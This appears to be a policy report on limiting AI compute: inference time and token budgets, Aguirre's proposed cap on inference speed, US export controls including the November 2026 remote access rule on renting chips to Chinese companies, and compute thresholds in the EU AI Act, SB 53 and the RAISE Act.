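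A limit on running time is simpler because whoever controls the machine only needs a clock. An agent that writes 50 tokens a second produces 4.3 million in a day, so a one-hour limit would hold it to 180,000. But 24 agents working in parallel could write 4.3 million tokens in that hour. McFadyen and colleagues found that several short attempts work best for answering separate questions and worst for tasks such as software engineering, where each step builds on changes the model has already made. A time limit would therefore hinder a long cyberattack more than a search for one fact.

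The operator could also get around a time limit by passing the work to a new agent. In the AISI experiments, when the running text exceeded 130,000 tokens, the software replaced earlier parts with a summary the model had written, which let the model continue. The operator could give a similar summary to a new agent every hour, much as a developer resumes training from a checkpoint. The limit would still be useful if a person had to approve each new agent.

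### Aguirre's cap on inference speed

In *How to not build AGI*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes a cap on the speed of inference and a training limit of 10²⁷ operations as part of a plan to prevent superintelligence. The plan would require companies to report any model that runs at more than 10¹⁸ FLOP/s (the peak 16-bit speed of about 1,000 H100s) and ban any that runs faster than 10²⁰ FLOP/s (about 100,000 H100s).

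The appendix, *Compute accounting technical details*, defines the speed as the compute used to produce the next output, divided by the time between outputs. That compute includes every calculation that could have affected the output. For a model running steadily, Aguirre takes this speed to be roughly that of the whole cluster.

Those two measures can give very different results. In the example of 20,000 agents, each agent uses 10¹³ FLOP/s. If the agents work for different people and never communicate, none affects another's output, so the strict definition counts each one separately, at one ten-millionth of the cap. The approximation adds together the compute of all 20,000. If the agents exchange messages and work on one project, the strict definition would also count them together.

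It makes sense for a rule aimed at superintelligence to treat connected agents as one system, but enforcing it would require checking which agents communicate. The approximation is easier to enforce but would affect ordinary services much more. For example, NVIDIA's 100-megawatt Rubin site has a peak 8-bit speed seven times the cap, so its owner could not use the whole site at full speed to serve a single model, even to many separate customers.

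Aguirre would enforce the cap mainly through the chips. Any cluster with fast connections and a speed of at least 10¹⁸ FLOP/s would need regular permission from a remote "governor", which would receive data on the cluster's use. By default the governor would be the company that sold the chips. It could issue expiring licences, possibly counted in tokens, or limit which chips may connect to each other. At first the United States would require this of chip makers, and later an international agency would oversee it. Aguirre says existing chips can support a first version, but the stronger forms of licensing still need the research described earlier.

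The cap is high enough to leave most present uses unaffected. For the 100-billion-parameter model, 10²⁰ FLOP/s would be enough to run 10 million agents at 50 tokens a second each. Aguirre accepts that a compute limit is a blunt tool and is unlikely to prevent AI powerful enough to disrupt society unless the limit is quite low. As chips get faster, the rules would also cover smaller and smaller clusters.

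### Small harmful uses

Someone who wants to cause harm may need to succeed at only one task. Ord gives the example of a thief who steals a model to get information about chemical or biological weapons. The thief can use a lot of inference compute on a few questions, so a model that would otherwise be too weak may be good enough to answer them.

A cyberattack carried out with a model can take little compute. The simulated attack needed at least 30 million tokens. The example model would need 6 × 10¹⁸ operations to process 30 million tokens, less than a millionth of the EU's training threshold. Eight H100s at 20 per cent utilisation could do the arithmetic in just over an hour, though memory delays would probably make the attack take longer. A customer in Anthropic's lowest tier could submit 30 million tokens in about 17 hours.

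Limits on chips, tokens per customer or total speed would therefore have to be extremely low to prevent such an attack. A budget of 2.5 million tokens per task looks more promising, since no model that AISI tested finished the attack within that budget. But newer models need fewer tokens for some tasks. With 2.5 million tokens, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time on the longest of AISI's short cybersecurity tasks, which take a person up to 12 hours. Like a fixed cap on training, a fixed token budget becomes less effective as models improve.

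Easier attacks need even less compute. On the hacking tasks that the models in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* could solve, most successes took fewer than 2.5 million tokens, and the success rate rose much more slowly after 150,000 tokens. A company that sells access to a model is more likely to stop this kind of misuse by examining customers' requests than by limiting their compute. Anthropic's policy, for example, allows it to slow down, suspend or close the account of a customer who breaks its rules.

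### Private hardware and developers' own agents

A company can enforce token limits only on customers who use its service. Ansari notes that when somebody runs a published model on their own machine, no outside party monitors it, so the only remaining controls are on the hardware. MIRI's draft treaty would leave clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored. A cluster of that size could run about 300 agents, by the same arithmetic as before.

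Someone with a private copy of a model still needs chips to run it, and the more inference each task requires, the less useful the copy is without them. Ord therefore expects inference scaling to make published and stolen models somewhat less useful to people who want to run them on a large scale. Hardware controls would help against someone running many agents, but not against someone running a few. An operator could also make many agents harder to monitor by spreading them across many sites and smaller cloud companies.

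Another gap is that published rate limits apply to customers, not to a developer's own agents, and a developer can give its staff as much inference as it likes. It can also use that inference to improve the next model by letting a model reason at length, training a new model to give equally good answers without the extra reasoning, and repeating the process.

AlphaGo Zero improved in this way and took 36 hours to overtake the version that had beaten the Go champion Lee Sedol. Ord wrote in 2025 that no developer was yet known to have done the same with a language model, and that the gains might soon run out. If the method worked, a developer could greatly improve its best model without outsiders noticing. A limit that covered only services to customers would not restrict this use.

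Almost none of the existing controls are reliable when the organisation running the model is a state or has a state's resources. Ansari rates 17 of the 20 methods as inadequate in that case and gives the other three, including rate limiting, a partial rating.

### What users would lose

A limit on total inference would affect ordinary users as well as dangerous ones. At a million tokens a second, the 1,000-chip cluster can complete about 35,000 tasks a day if each takes 2.5 million tokens, but only about 1,700 if each takes 50 million. A company under such a limit could raise prices, make customers wait or give each task less compute. Access is already unequal, since OpenAI charges ten times as much for the version of its models that uses the most inference. A tight limit would probably widen the gap, because the customers who pay the most would be the last to lose access.

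A budget per task would affect some users more than others. People who ask medical questions would lose little, judging by AISI's results, while programmers would lose help with long projects. AISI cites a test by Epoch AI in which a model used up to a billion tokens to rebuild existing software, making progress on work that would take an engineer weeks. A budget of 50 million tokens would have allowed the model only a twentieth of that maximum.

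In cybersecurity, a budget might hinder attackers more than defenders. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) compares agents on a set of hacking tasks with agents that investigate attacks. Success at hacking rose with spending, while the best investigator, Claude Opus 4.8, cost less than some agents that did worse. But defenders also search their own software for weaknesses, which is much the same work as hacking, so a budget low enough to stop an attacker could also stop a defender from finding the weakness first.

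## Rules on reporting and renting compute

Few laws limit how much compute a developer may use for training or inference. Most rules on compute either place duties on developers once a model passes a certain size or control who may buy and rent chips. The United States has tried both since 2023, but it withdrew or never finished most of its early rules.

### From reports to export controls

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and owners to report clusters with a peak speed above 10²⁰ operations a second. About 100,000 H100s have that peak speed at 16-bit precision. At 40 per cent utilisation, such a cluster would perform 10²⁶ operations in 29 days, so the government would have known about any site that could, in a month, train a reportable model. If a developer trained the model on a smaller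 cluster over a longer period, only the developer had to report.

In September 2024, BIS, the export-control agency, proposed requiring quarterly reports. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the proposal on 20 January 2025, before BIS had finished the rule.

The Commerce Department, which includes BIS, had also proposed a know-your-customer rule in January 2024. The rule would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report any that trained a large model capable of helping with cyberattacks. The legal basis for the identity checks was an order Trump signed in January 2021, so it remained in place when he revoked Biden's order. But the department never completed the rule.

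BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. It was the closest the United States has come to allocating compute among countries. Companies in 18 allied countries could buy unlimited numbers of advanced chips, and BIS would normally refuse licences for China and other countries under US arms embargoes. Every other country had a default allocation of 790 million TPP, which it could double by making security commitments to the United States, according to Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025).

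An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the default allocation came to about 50,000 H100s. At 40 per cent utilisation and 16-bit precision, these chips could perform 6.2 × 10²⁶ operations a year, enough for six training runs of 10²⁶ operations each. The allocation limited how many chips a country could import but not how long anyone could use them.

The rule had two other compute thresholds. A customer could import up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). Exporters needed a licence to send abroad the parameters of an unpublished model trained with 10²⁶ operations or more, as Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025) explains.

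Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. That month, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule, which the government never enforced. The rule formally ended on 19 November 2026, when BIS published a new rule on renting chips, according to BIS's *Advancing national security through technology leadership and vigilant export controls* (2026).

### The remote access rule of November 2026

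Companies based in China could not lawfully buy the most advanced American chips, but they appeared free to rent them in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips as data centres there began to serve Chinese customers.

Under the new rule, an exporter needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a foreign data centre that gives companies from restricted countries access to more than 12 million TPP. The restricted countries are China, including Macau, and others under US arms embargoes, such as Russia and Iran. A subsidiary in Singapore counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent is headquartered in China. BIS decides each application case by case.

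"Knowledge" includes being aware that something is very likely. If a data centre won't say who its customers are, BIS presumes that the exporter knows of a prohibited use unless the exporter can resolve the doubt. The exporter must also look beyond the data centre's direct customers. It needs a licence if it has reason to know that a customer from an unrestricted country is training models for a Chinese company or supplying models to one, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

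The licence requirement continues after the chips arrive. Suppose a data centre in Malaysia buys 5,000 H100s for local customers and later rents 1,000 of them to a Chinese company. The rented chips have a combined TPP of 15.8 million, so the data centre needs a licence from BIS even though the chips have not moved. The requirement applies to whoever holds the hardware, including American companies that run data centres abroad, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

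BIS adds together the compute at data centres that share resources and workloads as one system. The connection between them can be digital, so a provider cannot avoid the threshold by putting 500 H100s in each of two buildings and running one job across both. It is less clear whether BIS also adds together the compute that several Chinese customers rent. WilmerHale describes a total across all covered companies, while Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) advises data centres to keep a running total for each group of related customers. If BIS counted each group separately, one large data centre could rent 700 H100s to each of many Chinese companies.

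Data centres that already provided more than 12 million TPP to restricted companies have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. WilmerHale points out that the rule does not identify which existing prohibition these licences would lift.

The rule exempts compute used only for commercial recommender systems, which rank or suggest products, services or content. Systems that generate content do not qualify, so a shopping site could use the exemption to choose which products to show each customer, but not to write the product descriptions. The supplier has to tell BIS who the customer is, how much compute the customer gets and what checks the supplier made. Katten warns that the rule's introduction contradicts this exemption by requiring operators that serve recommender systems to get a licence after 90 days.

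The rule does not cover data centres in the United States, because the chips installed there are not exported. A Chinese company could therefore rent 10,000 H100s in Virginia without a licence under this rule. Without the know-your-customer rule proposed in 2024, a Malaysian data centre now has to investigate its customers' owners more thoroughly than an American one does. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, expects the government to clarify how the rule treats American sites.

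Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil for any purpose, because the US government thinks chips sent there are especially likely to be diverted. American-owned recipients are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports. These list the parties, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date, according to National Law Review (2026). Holland & Knight reports a licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved companies. The rule also makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to have advanced chips made at foreign factories.

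### Twelve million TPP as chips and operations

Since TPP is speed in trillions of operations a second times bit length, the threshold corresponds to a 16-bit peak of:

12,000,000 × 10¹² ÷ 16 = 7.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

Exceeding that speed takes 758 H100s. At 40 per cent utilisation, they perform about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, or 9.5 × 10²⁴ a year. That is slightly less than the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ for a single model, and reaching 10²⁶ would take more than ten years. With 8-bit numbers, the chips could perform twice as many operations, about 1.9 × 10²⁵ a year.

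Aggregate TPP is the sum of the chips' ratings, so the length of a rental does not affect it. The next table compares four rentals by Chinese companies, assuming 16-bit numbers and 40 per cent utilisation.

| Rental | TPP | Operations | Above the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100s for one day | 15.8 million | 3.4 × 10²² | Yes |
| 757 H100s for 116 days | Just under 12 million | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | No |
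| 757 H100s for three years | Just under 12 million | 2.8 × 10²⁵ | No |
| 700 H100s at each of ten unlinked data centres for a year | 11.1 million at each | 8.7 × 10²⁵ | No |

The one-day rental is above the threshold, although the three-year rental performs more than 800 times as many operations. The 116-day rental would provide enough compute to train DeepSeek-V3. The rule limits how much compute a Chinese company can use at once in one place, but not for how long or how much in total.

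The ten data centres show another gap. The customer could use them for separate experiments or inference, and they would not count as linked. If the customer trained one model across all ten, the data centres would share a workload and count as linked. By the earlier arithmetic for a model with 100 billion active parameters, 757 H100s could run about 4,000 to 15,000 agents.

It takes fewer chips to exceed the threshold if they are newer. National Law Review calculates that 223 Blackwell Ultras are enough. TPP is based on a chip's highest-rated number format, which for the Blackwell Ultra is 4 bits. A developer that trains in 8 bits cannot use the extra speed of the 4-bit format, so 222 Blackwell Ultras would perform 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations a year at 40 per cent utilisation, about a quarter less than 757 H100s.

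BIS could turn the threshold into a limit on total compute by granting licences for a fixed number of accelerator-hours, or licences that expire when the customer reaches a set FLOP total. The data centre could count the hours from its existing billing records. This use of licences is an inference, since the rule sets no such condition.

### Whether BIS may regulate a service

Export controls traditionally apply to goods, software and technology sent abroad. A company that rents out chips keeps the hardware and sells only its use. BIS previously advised cloud companies that providing computing capacity was not subject to its export regulations, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology.

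WilmerHale questions whether BIS has the authority to impose every part of the new rule without a change in the law. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would explicitly extend export controls to the use of chips through the cloud. The House of Representatives passed it, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), but it has not become law. BIS's support suggests it thought it needed the extra power, though it may have wanted Congress to remove doubt about powers it already had.

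BIS's authority looks strongest for new shipments, because export law has long allowed it to restrict hardware according to its intended use. It is more open to challenge where chips are already in a foreign data centre and the owner accepts a Chinese customer. BIS calls this an "in-country transfer", which its existing regulations define as a change in the end use or end user of an item within a foreign country. A court would have to decide whether someone who rents time on a chip is its end user.

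BIS also interpreted an older rule broadly. The rule, from October 2023, requires a licence to export chips "for an entity" based in China, and BIS says this has always included chips in a foreign data centre where a Chinese company uses more than half of the compute. Under this interpretation, a data centre with 1,000 H100s that rents 600 of them to a Chinese company is covered, although the 600 chips have a TPP of only 9.5 million. A data centre with 10,000 H100s that rents 1,000 of them to a Chinese company is not covered by the older rule, but it exceeds the new threshold.

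This interpretation creates a fairness problem because BIS wants companies that broke the older rule to report themselves, even if they had understood it more narrowly. Katten recommends that these companies speak to a lawyer before reporting.

### ChinaTalk's estimate of the effect

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies rent about a fifth of China's AI compute abroad. Its April 2026 estimate, made before it built a new model, was more than a third. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, expected the share to reach a quarter by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027, according to Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, which draws on a Nikkei Asia report.

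Rented chips matter more for large training runs because they are in bigger clusters than most Chinese-made chips. ChinaTalk estimates that rented compute equivalent to about 1.2 million H100s makes up a third of what China can use to train its most advanced models. Chinese companies would need almost 1,600 unlinked data centres to replace that compute with rentals just below the new threshold. Splitting up rentals could help a small developer, but it could not preserve access on the present scale.

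The model measures how much later Chinese companies reach a given amount of compute than they would have without the rule. It counts installed chips in clusters of more than 2,000, including chips rented abroad. Every 10 percentage points of rented compute that the rule stops puts China's frontier compute a little more than a month further behind by the end of 2028. Stopping half of the rented compute would cause a delay of somewhat over five months.

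The largest unknown is how much the rule will stop, which accounts for about half of the spread in the model's results. This depends on how many licences BIS approves, how broadly it interprets the exemption for recommender systems, and how many companies rent through intermediaries or break the rule.

The exemption could matter a lot. DayOne, which runs the two largest data centres with probable Chinese tenants in the Malaysian state of Johor, gets 69 per cent of its revenue from a company with a short-video platform, which ChinaTalk thinks is ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Using chips to choose which videos to show people could qualify, but using the same chips to train a chatbot would not. The bill for the chips would look the same in both cases, so BIS would need other evidence of how they were used.

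ChinaTalk calls its figures illustrative. It estimates a delay in compute. The delay in what Chinese models can do would probably be shorter, because Chinese developers can learn from American models or train on their outputs. The estimate also leaves out the new restrictions on chip factories, which could reduce China's supply further. But Chinese companies could get more compute by renting more chips in the United States, if the rule continues to allow it.

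### Thresholds for developers

The EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act place duties on a model's developer based on the total compute used to train the model. The table gives each law's main provisions.

| | EU AI Act | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | More than 10²⁵ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations |
| Who has the main duties | The model's provider, whatever its size | Developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Developers with annual revenue above $500 million |
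| Main duties | Notify the Commission, evaluate and reduce risks, secure the model, report serious incidents | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model, report critical incidents within 15 days | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours |
| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
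| Duties begin | August 2025 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

A developer may exceed any of these thresholds without asking permission. It has the same basic duties for a model trained with 10²⁷ operations as for one just over the threshold. The laws therefore differ from the training caps in MIRI's draft treaty and the pause that Sanders and Casar proposed.

In the EU, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the compute threshold or learning that it will, but it can argue that its model poses no systemic risk. The California law counts compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as for the original training, so a model can cross that law's threshold after its release.

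The revenue test can matter more than the compute test. A new company with little revenue could train a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations and avoid most of the duties in the two American states, while a company with $600 million in revenue that trained the same model would have all of them. In the EU, both companies would have the same duties.

All three laws rely on developers to count their own compute, and none requires cloud companies to report a customer's total. Under the November rule, suppliers and data centres must investigate customers, but they don't have to find out how much compute went into any model. If a Chinese company trained a model on 757 rented H100s for three years and sold it in Europe, the model would exceed the EU threshold, but the company would have rented too few chips to need an American licence.

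### What Malaysia's figures could add

Malaysia's planned disclosures of GPU imports and power use could help BIS check what suppliers report. By ChinaTalk's count, three sites in Johor account for about 94 per cent of the overseas compute that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants, so Malaysia's records could cover most of the known rentals.

Suppose a data centre declares that it has imported 10,000 H100s. Their combined TPP is 158 million, about 13 times the threshold, so BIS would know that the site is large enough to investigate. If the chips drew far less power than expected, some might be idle or might have been moved elsewhere. BIS would still need the data centre's customer records to identify the tenant, and Malaysia would have to agree to share its figures.

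The plan is a promise to collect information and does not limit how many chips a data centre may have or rent out. Its value for enforcement will depend on whether Malaysian officials inspect the sites and punish false reports.

### The record of enforcement

The remote access rule has been in force for only a few weeks, and existing providers have until February to obtain licences. Most of the evidence so far comes from companies' reactions and from older investigations.

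Some companies have become more cautious. In early November, before BIS released the rule, Oracle cancelled a reported five-year lease of 100,000 chips to the Chinese company Tencent after US officials expressed concern. Even if the chips were only H100s, the lease would have been more than 130 times the new threshold. Since the rule came out, the chip makers TSMC and Samsung have begun to pause shipments to ByteDance, Baidu and several phone companies, according to a Financial Times report that ChinaTalk cites.

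BIS has also withheld licences. The Chinese companies ByteDance and Alibaba applied to install 1.12 million H200 chips in their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and BIS returned all the applications without acting on them. Its handling of these applications does not show how it will treat foreign data centres that want to rent chips to the two companies. BIS expects about 100 additional licence applications a year under the new rule.

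The investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting NVIDIA chips to China, shows how slowly a case can move. The Commerce Department opened it in 2024 and asked NVIDIA for sales records in May 2025. In June, NVIDIA stopped selling to Megaspeed, and American agents and Singapore police inspected the company, according to a government statement that ABC News reports. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation, which was still open in November 2026. By then, Megaspeed had reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of NVIDIA chips.

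A customer could complete several 90-day training runs in the time that investigation has taken. A penalty years later may deter other companies, but it cannot take back a model that has already been trained. BIS can act sooner by refusing licences for new chips, but a data centre that already has enough chips can keep operating.

Political support for enforcement is uncertain. BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it, which WilmerHale takes as a sign of disagreement within the government. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that Commerce was late to restrict exports to Megaspeed, and Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have delayed to avoid a dispute with China. ChinaTalk doubts that Commerce will enforce the rule strictly, since BIS remains in charge of the licences.

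The US government could also pressure countries that tolerate evasion. According to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), possible measures include restrictions on these countries' exports to the United States, further licence requirements and trade blacklisting. Threatening such measures might persuade a country such as Malaysia to inspect its data centres more closely, but imposing them would punish a whole country for rentals its government may not have known about.
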